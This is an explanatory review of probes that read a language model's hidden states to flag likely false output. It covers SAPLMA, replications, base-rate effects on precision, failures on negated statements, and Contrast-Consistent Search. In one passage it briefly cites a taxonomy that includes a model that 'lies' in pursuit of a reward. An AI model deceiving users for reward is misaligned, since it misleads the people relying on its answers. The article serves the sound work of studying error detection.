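# Using hidden-state truthfulness detectors to flag unreliable language model output in practice

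## How a truthfulness detector reads a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The text is usually fluent and sometimes wrong. The model may invent a court case, misdate an event, or report something that isn't in the document it was given. Researchers call such output hallucination, though they disagree about what the term covers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) counts every kind of error, including biased answers and failures of common sense, and cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for the concept.

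A truthfulness detector is a small classifier that takes internal numbers a language model computes while reading or writing a passage and turns them into a score for how likely the passage is to be wrong. The proposal to run such a classifier alongside a working model and mark doubtful statements for users goes back to Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), which named the method SAPLMA. Much of the method's appeal is that it adds very little computation, since the model has to compute those numbers anyway.

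### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state (Aiersilan, 2026, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*). A 50-token answer therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, or more than 6.5 million numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one of those tokens, and repeats the process.

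Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model's hidden states should carry information about truth because the model needs it to predict the next words. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to say that people once held this misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well must compute something that differs between the two sentences. This makes a truth signal plausible, but the difference could instead reflect something that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a sentence is.

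### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that a builder trains on hidden states while leaving the language model itself unchanged. The basic version is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A simple detector computes p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the text is wrong, h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts the total, including b, to a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier instead outputs the probability that a statement is true. To train the detector, developers collect hidden states with known labels and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. For Llama-3.1-8B, w and b contain 4,097 numbers in total.

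Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. In a set of labelled answers, the correct ones average (1, 2) and the wrong ones average (3, 1). A simple probe can use the arrow from the first average to the second, (2, −1), as w. Setting b = −2.5 gives p = 0.5 at the point halfway between the averages. For a new answer with h = (2.5, 1), the sum is 5 − 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe's estimated chance of an error is about 82%. An answer at (1.2, 1.8) gives a sum of −1.9 and a p of about 0.13.

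In this example, the points where p = 0.5 form a straight line. With thousands of numbers, they form a flat surface called a hyperplane, with correct answers mostly on one side and wrong ones mostly on the other.

Real hidden states resemble the toy case fairly closely. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The arrow between the averages alone reached 0.834. When they removed that direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499. Logistic regression over all the numbers reached 0.952, largely because it can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot among right answers and among wrong ones.

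More complex probes have performed little better than linear ones. Aiersilan compared linear probes with small neural networks on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the two never differed by more than 0.01 AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also gives a reason in principle to prefer linear probes. A multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the signal was already in the hidden states. Linear probes are also fast, taking under half a millisecond per answer once the hidden states have been computed.

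### Which layer, which token, whose labels

Anyone building a detector first has to pick a layer to read. The early layers deal mostly with the surface of the words, and the last ones mostly with choosing the next token. In Aiersilan's tests on ordinary-language benchmarks, the best layer was between the 13th and 18th of 32 for Llama and Mistral models, and between the 19th and 25th of 28 for Qwen. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) also found the best layer somewhere between the middle and the end. Lee and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by averaging five probes on the five best-scoring layers, which were usually neighbours. This scored 0.954, against 0.941 for always using the middle layer. At a setting that catches 90% of the errors, that small difference means 15 to 20% fewer false alarms.

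The choice of token can matter more. The hidden state at each token reflects only that token and those before it, so many builders read the last token, whose hidden state can reflect the whole answer. Orgad and colleagues found that reading the token that carries the answer works better. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that token is "Hartford". On trivia questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe there from the last token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. This method requires finding the answer within the sentence, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model call. *Grounding Probes* instead averages over all tokens of the response.

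A probe can also read the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so a product could refuse or run a search instead of answering. This early reading scored 0.76 on the same trivia questions, but it cannot distinguish between good and bad answers to a given question.

The next step is to collect answers labeled right or wrong. Many studies use a benchmark that supplies both a right and a wrong answer to each question, and run both through the model. If a dataset has no wrong answers, researchers have to create them. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false ones. The other method is to let the model answer freely and mark its answers against a key, as Orgad and colleagues did.

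Supplied pairs give clean, balanced data but optimistic scores. Aiersilan's linear probes scored 0.904 to 1.000 on them. The last-token probes of Orgad and colleagues scored 0.71 to 0.86 on three representative datasets of freely written answers from models of about the same size. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose. But a detector in practical use reads only text that the model wrote, so the second set of figures is the better guide to how well it will perform.

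The text a detector is used on also differs from its training data in subject, format and type of mistake. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. In the two-number example, the arrow from correct to wrong answers might be (1, 2) for a new set of questions instead of (2, −1). These two arrows are at right angles, so the old weights give 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Both groups then get the same average score, even though they are as far apart as before. Lee and colleagues report that the arrows of their real datasets are also at right angles to one another.

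Truthfulness probes lose accuracy on questions unlike their training data. A probe that Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on new questions from that benchmark but 54% of the time on eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three subjects (trivia, medicine and school mathematics) and tested them on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, where chance is 0.5. More varied training data helps. When Liu and colleagues trained on over 40 datasets, they reached about 70% accuracy on kinds of task left out of training, which is well above chance but still far below 82%.

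### Four things a detector may predict

"Truthfulness" covers four different targets, and a probe trained for one may be of little use for another. Suppose a customer asks a shop's customer assistant how long a refund takes. The assistant works from a handbook that says 30 days, but the shop cut the period to 14 days last month.

*Truth in the world* means agreement with the facts, regardless of what is written in the handbook, so "14 days" is true and "30 days" is false. Azaria and Mitchell aimed to detect this kind of truth.

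*Support in the supplied documents* gives the opposite labels in this case. "30 days" is grounded because the handbook supports it, and "14 days" is not. *Grounding Probes* tries to detect this kind of support, which suits products that summarise files or answer from a company's records. A grounding detector that passes "30 days" is working correctly, even though the customer gets the wrong information.

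*Correctness of an answer* depends on the question. "Refunds go back to the original card" may be true and in the handbook, but it is not a correct answer to "How long does a refund take?" Researchers usually check answers against an answer key, sometimes crudely. Mrykhin and Malykh, for example, counted a trivia answer as right if it contained the expected string of characters.

*What the model treats as true* is the hardest target to identify. If the training data held many copies of the old refund policy, the model may process "30 days" just as it processes an established fact. Nobody can label this target directly, so Azaria and Mitchell used facts that the training data probably contained and took truth in the world as a proxy. There is evidence that what a model treats as true can differ from what it writes. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to select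 one. For some types of error, including questions that the model mostly got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The probe could use the hidden states to select the right answer in cases where the model's usual output was wrong.

### Why a low truthfulness score is not evidence of lying

A truthfulness detector cannot distinguish a deliberate falsehood from an accidental one, because its training labels record only whether statements are true or false, not whether anyone intended to deceive. Findings like the one above, and the word "lying" in Azaria and Mitchell's title, can wrongly suggest that it detects deception.

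A language model can produce a false statement by accident for many mechanical reasons, and Azaria and Mitchell list three. First, a model writes one token at a time and cannot go back, so it may begin a sentence in a way that leads to a false ending. Since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening, and in March 2023 GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, several correct wordings may split the probability among themselves, leaving a single incorrect one as the most likely. Third, systems commonly pick the next token partly at random, so they sometimes pick a false word by chance.

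*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from misconceptions learned in training, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. All four can produce the same false sentence, and a probe trained only on right-or-wrong labels cannot tell them apart.

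### From a score to a flag

To act on a score, a product must set a threshold and flag any answer with p above it. Suppose a detector has scored 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and flags 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones. The base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, is 20%. Recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of correct answers that are flagged, is 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 16 of 24, or 67%. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both recall and the false positive rate.

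Precision follows from the other three. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for the base rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are correct and flagged. With the table's figures, precision is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67, or 67%. The same detector would have a precision of 89% on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong, and 14% on a product where 2% are wrong. The share of wrong answers varies this much within ordinary work. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a dataset with human labels, 22% of Llama-3-8B's summaries contained hallucinations, compared with 88% of the texts it wrote from structured data.

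AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one correct answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score. The 100 answers form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so if the wrong answer scores higher in 1,440 of them, AUROC is 0.90. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a product will raise.

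A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about seven of every ten answers scored at 0.7 are wrong. A detector can rank answers perfectly without being calibrated. Because the constant b absorbs the base rate of wrong answers in the training data, a change in that rate alone makes the probabilities inaccurate. If half the training answers were wrong but only 20% are wrong in use, a probe that outputs 0.5 should output 0.2.

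### Rival signals

A probe is useful only if it has some advantage over other ways of spotting errors. The simplest alternative uses token probabilities, assuming that a model gives lower probability to words it is likely to get wrong. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Text-only classifiers are separate models that process the question, any documents and the answer without using the hidden states. A system can also search the web for each claim and compare the claim with the results.

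Which of these methods performs best depends heavily on the test. On trivia with Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues' best probe scored 0.85, against 0.75 for the best use of token probabilities and 0.74 for P(True). Farquhar and colleagues, averaging over 30 combinations of task and model, found semantic entropy ahead at 0.790, with a logistic regression on the final hidden state at 0.687. A stronger probe may have been possible, since the best layer is often an earlier one. Aiersilan got the opposite result, with no method based on repeated answers scoring above 0.541, but attributes it to the supplied pairs, because those methods measure the model's uncertainty about the question and don't use the answer being tested. Repeated answers also take a lot of computation, as Farquhar and colleagues generated ten per question.

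### What a product requires

A detector that scores well on a benchmark must still meet three requirements to be useful in practice. First, it has to stay valid on live text from the product's model. Most public measurements come from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and many from models a tenth that size, far smaller than the leading commercial systems of 2026. Second, whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's hidden states, and customers who use a closed model over the internet normally receive only text. Third, the flags have to be right often enough, at the product's own base rate of errors, to justify withholding an answer, sending it to a person for review, or paying for a search.

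## The first proposal for practical use: SAPLMA, 2023

SAPLMA stands for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. Azaria and Mitchell presented it in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, and intended it from the start for use in a product. The system could mark doubtful statements for the reader, and it could also delete a false statement and have the model write another.

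To train the classifier, Azaria and Mitchell needed statements that were clearly true or clearly false, fell into separate topics, and concerned facts that were probably in the model's training data. They found no such dataset, so they built one.

### Six topics of true and false statements

The dataset has 6,084 sentences: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 about scientific facts. For every topic except the last, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table, such as a list of elements with a column for each property. They used a template to turn an entry into a true sentence, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false one, they took the value from another row at random, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values matched, they drew again. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts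 and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 that either person questioned.

Swapping table entries takes little effort and gives reliable labels, but many of the resulting falsehoods are absurd. For example, the dataset includes the claim that the whale has large ears and is good at digging up termites. Few language models would write that, so a classifier can do well on such sentences and still fail to detect the errors that models make.

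Azaria and Mitchell fed the sentences to two open models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. Both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. They recorded the hidden state of each sentence's last token at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32, and trained a separate classifier for each layer.

The classifier is a small neural network that passes the 4,096 numbers through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A final unit outputs the probability that the sentence is true, so a low score is the warning sign here. The network has about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same hidden state. Training took five passes through the data, and Azaria and Mitchell did not tune the network's settings.

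They always tested the classifier on a topic left out of its training. For the test on cities, for example, they trained it only on the other five topics. This was meant to make it rely on something that true sentences on all topics share, rather than on how true sentences about cities tend to look.

Half the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. SAPLMA's average accuracy was 71% on OPT-6.7b at layer 20 and 83% on Llama 2 7B at layer 16, the best layer for each model. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On Llama 2 it was 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements, and on OPT it ranged from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. Azaria and Mitchell suspect this is because the models' training data contained more about cities and companies than about the rarer animals and elements.

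In the OPT experiments, the alternatives all did much worse. The same network trained on the output of BERT, an older language model, reached 54%. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it to judge the next sentence also gave 54%. Comparing the probability of a sentence after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that" gave 56%. OPT's hidden states therefore separated true sentences from false ones far better than its answers or probabilities did.

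Raw sentence probability is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". SAPLMA's truth scores were 0.03 for the first sentence and 0.62 for the second.

Azaria and Mitchell also checked for memorisation. The OPT classifier got 86% of its own training sentences right, but when they randomly shuffled the true and false labels, training accuracy fell to 62.5%, so the network can't have been storing individual answers. This suggests that it found a real pattern in the hidden states, though the pattern could still be something other than truth.

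### Sentences that OPT wrote itself

A deployed detector would be used only on text from its own model, but neither OPT nor Llama 2 had written any of the sentences in the six-topic dataset. For a second test, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements from outside the dataset and had it write the next sentence after each one. They removed sentences that made no factual claim, such as remarks about what the writer was familiar with, which left 245. Three people checked each sentence on the web. They agreed 98% of the time and marked 48.6% of the sentences as true.

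For this test, Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifiers on all six topics, with 14 runs per layer. The table compares the results with OPT's earlier scores on the held-out topics. For the last two columns, they used 30% of the new sentences to choose a better threshold and tested on the remaining 70%.

| OPT-6.7b layer | Accuracy, held-out topics | Accuracy, OPT's own sentences, threshold 0.5 | AUROC, OPT's own sentences | Tuned threshold | Accuracy with tuned threshold |
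|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 55.7% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 60.3% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 61.3% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 69.9% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 63.6% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 71.3% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 61.9% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 70.5% |

At the standard threshold of 0.5, accuracy was between 56% and 64%. The best layer also changed, from 20 for the sentences made from tables to 28 for OPT's own text, so a builder who chose the layer using the table sentences would have chosen the wrong one for OPT's text. Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess as to why the best layer changed.

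The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, although fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell do not break down the errors, but the totals allow a rough estimate for layer 28. The classifier labeled about 85% of the true sentences and about 56% of the false ones as true. As a detector of false statements, it therefore had a recall of about 44% and a false positive rate of about 15%. With about half of OPT's sentences false, three quarters of its flags would have been correct. If only one sentence in ten were false, the same rates would give a precision of about 24%.

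### A fair ranking and a bad threshold

The scores ranked the sentences better than an accuracy of 64% might suggest, with an AUROC of 0.76. But most scores were too high, and more than half of the false sentences scored above the 0.5 threshold. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy from 64% to 71% at layer 28 and by 6 to 9 points at the other four layers.

One explanation Azaria and Mitchell offer for the high scores is that the truth of free-written sentences is less clear-cut. For instance, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. Azaria and Mitchell also suggest that the classifier may call any plausible sentence true. This second explanation seems more likely, because the judges agreed closely and many of the training falsehoods were implausible. Later work on other hallucinations also supports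 this explanation. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe one kind of hallucination whose hidden states largely overlap with those of factual output, which makes standard detectors ineffective against it.

The tuned result rests on very few sentences. Seventy per cent of 245 is about 171, and the usual 95% margin for an accuracy of 71.3% on 171 sentences is

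1.96 × √(0.713 × 0.287 / 171) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 78%. Training the classifier 14 times averages out the luck of the starting weights, but it can't make up for the small number of sentences. The lead of layer 28 over layer 32 amounts to one or two sentences.

A threshold tuned on one kind of text can also work badly on another. Azaria and Mitchell print layer 28's scores for 17 short example sentences, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all but one correctly. A threshold of 0.88 would flag five of the ten true ones, including "The world is round and rotates" and "Harry Potter is an imaginary figure". The examples are hand-picked, so the count is a poor estimate of the error rate, but it shows that a threshold raised to suit OPT's prose can flag simpler sentences that are true. Azaria and Mitchell accept this kind of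 error because they think it is better to mark a true sentence as unsure than to promote a false one.

They also gave GPT-4 the 245 sentences, 30 at a time, and asked it to mark each one true or false. It got 84% right, with a margin of error under 5 points, so it was clearly more accurate than the tuned classifier. The comparison favors GPT-4 a little, because it is much more capable than OPT-6.7b and probably knew more of the facts. SAPLMA also takes far less computation to run. But a company that wanted to check OPT's output in 2023 could have flagged errors more accurately by asking another model.

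### What Azaria and Mitchell claimed, and what they left untested

Azaria and Mitchell refer in their abstract to SAPLMA's "practical applicability in real-world scenarios", and they write in their conclusion that the method can filter out incorrect information before it reaches the user. In the limitations section, however, they acknowledge that all their tests were in English. They expected a classifier trained in one language to work in another but had not tried it.

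The models also processed each sentence on its own. In a longer answer, the hidden state at the end of a sentence also reflects the sentences before it, so a low score might be due to an earlier false sentence. Azaria and Mitchell suggest subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement from the current one and training the classifier on these differences, but they did not test this. The lack of testing on longer answers is a serious gap for a product, because assistants mostly write in paragraphs.

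Azaria and Mitchell did not test SAPLMA with users either. They planned an experiment in which one group would use an ordinary language model and another would use one with SAPLMA attached, and they hoped to show that people trust a self-checking system more. More trust is only a benefit if the flags are reliable. At the recall estimated above, SAPLMA would have left more than half of the false statements unmarked, and readers might have assumed that unmarked statements were safe.

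Azaria and Mitchell offer some sensible advice for anyone building a product. They propose a middle category for statements the classifier is unsure of, which the system would mark for caution. It would delete and rewrite statements that look plainly false. They also say that training on sentences from the same source as the test sentences would probably give much higher accuracy. They avoided this because they wanted to know whether a general truth signal exists. A company would have no reason to avoid it, so it matters whether same-source training does improve accuracy that much.

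### Better falsehoods and real model output

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, after repeating the original study. They obtained the code from Azaria and Mitchell and trained 20 classifiers per layer on the published sentences. The results were nearly identical, with 83% on Llama 2 at layer 16 and 71% on OPT at layer 20. On the 245 sentences OPT had generated, layers 28 and 32 again did best, with tuned accuracies of 72.0% and 72.6%, though this time the last layer was slightly ahead. Because the sentences were the same, the repetition confirms the calculation but doesn't narrow the 7-point margin.

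They then replaced the random swaps with plausible ones, which they chose using perplexity, a measure that is low when a text is probable under a given model. For each true statement, they filled the template with every other value in the table and computed each version's perplexity under the model being tested. They kept a fact only if the true version ranked among the lowest tenth, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. For the false version, they sampled from candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, favouring the lowest. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has "Tantalum has the symbol Cs", while the new one has "Tantalum has the symbol Tm".

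This left roughly 1,600 sentences for each model on five topics. The scientific facts were left out because they had not come from a table. The false sentences were now often more probable than the true ones. With Llama 2 at layer 16, a classifier trained on the original sentences scored 83% on the original sentences for these five topics and 74% on the new ones. With OPT at layer 20, the score fell from 72% to 65%. Llama 2's score on cities hardly changed, at 89%, while its score on animals fell from 79% to 58%, although the new animal set has only 116 sentences. Training on the new sentences instead raised Llama 2's average to only 77%.

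Some of SAPLMA's original accuracy came from falsehoods that were easy to spot, but on Llama 2 it kept well over half of its lead over guessing. The part of the original claim that held up best is that hidden states carry information about whether a templated fact is true, even when the sentence's probability is misleading.

The second dataset consisted of answers the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a collection from 14 quiz websites, and had each model answer every question ten times in full sentences. GPT-4o mini checked the answers against the answer key. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, reasoning that the model must know something about these facts but be prone to get them wrong. The answers to one question included both "Arthur was married to Guinevere" and "Lancelot was married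 to Guinevere". The final dataset had about 5,000 sentences per model.

SAPLMA nearly failed here. Servedio and colleagues trained it on sentences from 13 of the websites and tested it on the 14th. Even with the advantage of training on the model's own writing, its average accuracy was only 56% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. On a similar set built from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, it was 48% to 54%. Classifiers trained on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences did not transfer well to the new trivia answers either.

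Choosing a new threshold brought no real improvement on the trivia answers. For Llama 2 at layer 16, the average went from 59.4% to 58.7%. A new threshold could help with OPT's 245 sentences because much of the problem there was that the scores were too high. On the trivia answers, the classifier ranked statements poorly, which no threshold can fix. In one printed example, it gave "Roquefort cheese is made from cow's milk" a score of 0.85 and the correct version, with sheep's milk, 0.79.

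Servedio and colleagues conclude that their results "partially" validate the earlier findings, and that current probes are inadequate for judging model output in real-world use. The trivia test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because it keeps only questions the model gets right about half the time. In ordinary use, a model gets some questions nearly always right and others nearly always wrong, so much of a probe's accuracy can come from recognising which kind of question it has been given, as it did for Orgad and colleagues' question-only probe. The 59% accuracy therefore probably underestimates how SAPLMA would perform in a product, but it fairly measures how well SAPLMA could tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The labels may also have lowered the scores somewhat, since GPT-4o mini assigned them and Servedio and colleagues say more thorough human checking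 would help.

### SAPLMA against newer detectors

The original test appears easy for newer language models. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a SAPLMA-style classifier on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences using Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell when they changed the wording of the sentences. They also cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's classifiers failed on negated versions of the sentences they were trained on.

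SAPLMA's design still compares fairly well with newer ones. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes of various designs and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. When the test data differed more from the training data, no newer type of probe was consistently better than SAPLMA, provided that SAPLMA read a middle layer and averaged the hidden states over the whole answer. Azaria and Mitchell had left averaging for future work. When the training data came from a different task, SAPLMA scored 0.25 with averaging and 0.09 when it read only the last token.

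Those scores are prediction-rejection ratios. To compute one, researchers discard a model's answers one by one, starting with the most doubtful, and track the average quality of the answers that remain. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.63 when the training and test data came from the same dataset, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 under larger shifts. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 throughout. When another language model judged answer quality, SAPLMA lost less but still fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55.

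For short answers, at least, a product team could therefore do worse with SAPLMA than with token probabilities when its traffic differs much from the training data. On long answers, token probabilities were no better than chance, and SAPLMA scored 0.32 on data like its training data but no more than 0.12 on other data. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a wider comparison covering 16 detectors and 17 datasets, likewise finds that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable performance but does not guarantee robust gains.

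Stacey and colleagues also tried combining the two signals, relying on SAPLMA for text that resembles the training data and shifting towards the answer's probability as the text becomes less similar. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57, but it did not help with long answers. It also isn't ready for live use, because it ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, whereas a product has to score answers one at a time.

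## Negated and reworded statements: what the detector has learned

Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on new topics, but nearly all their sentences were short affirmative statements. A classifier trained on such sentences might learn to recognise truth, or only something that accompanies truth in simple sentences. Its scores on these sentences would look the same either way. To find out which, researchers have to change the sentences so that the two no longer occur together. Adding "not" is the easiest change, because it reverses a statement's truth and leaves the other words almost untouched.

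### SAPLMA on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran this test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, using Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and another 10,000 sentences about capital cities. For each topic and layer, they trained ten classifiers and kept the most accurate one, which slightly inflates the results. They then negated statements from two topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

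| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

For the columns without "wider training", the classifiers were trained only on the original sentences from the other topics. For wider training, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other topic. Even then, accuracy stayed between 53% and 63%.

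Dubanowska and colleagues later described SAPLMA's accuracy on negated sentences as random, but on negated scientific facts it was 37%, which is worse than random. If the classifier had learned to detect sentences that are true and contain no negation, one of the possibilities Levinstein and Herrmann raise, it would call every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. The lower accuracy means that the classifier was still responding to something related to truth, but often in the wrong direction.

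Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better training sentences can fully solve the problem. They compare a probe to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach a camel. A probe might likewise learn "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". A builder can rule out some of these with well-chosen examples. But training labels are reliable only for statements whose truth is settled, and those tend to be widely believed and easy to verify, while flags are most useful in a product for claims that nobody has checked yet.

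They also object that a probe may extract information from the hidden states that the model never uses, so the probe's score need not reflect what the model treats as true. They give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his opinions. The objection matters less for a product that only has to flag errors, because accurate scores are enough.

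### Contrast-Consistent Search

If the labels are the problem, a probe trained without them might avoid it. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed such a probe in 2022 and called the method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. It uses pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. Since exactly one of the two is true, a probe that tracks truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

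(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid this penalty by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises scores near 0.5. This second penalty is 0.25 for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0009 for a pair scored 0.97 and 0.03. Neither term depends on which statement is true.

A probe can therefore do very well by giving 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardising the hidden states of the two groups separately, which should hide the grammatical difference. This did not work when Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Across all their training runs, accuracy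 ranged from 50% to 57%. For CCS, 50% is the lowest possible score, because its two outputs have no fixed meaning and the tester can swap them.

Grammar aside, consistency alone cannot single out truth. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't both, also equals 1. This holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed".

CCS has done better in other studies. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, though only 62% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the left-to-right design of LLaMA and GPT. In a later test on Llama 3 8B, CCS was 85% accurate on new topics, but the standard deviation between training runs was over 6 points, and a developer without labels cannot tell which runs are good. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves thought there was probably a better way to standardise the hidden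 states.

### Two directions instead of one

The classifiers may have failed on negated sentences because the hidden states contain no general truth signal, or because the classifiers missed one that was there. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence for the second explanation in 2023. Their linear probes failed on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones, but probes trained on both kinds of statement about one topic worked on both kinds about other topics.

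Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a geometric explanation. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state of the dataset the statement comes from, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The arrow t_G is a general truth direction, which always points from false to true. The meaning of the second arrow, t_P, depends on the grammar. Among affirmative statements the true ones lie further along it, but among negated statements the false ones do. Bürger and colleagues estimate both arrows by least squares, which minimizes the total squared difference between the real and modelled hidden states.

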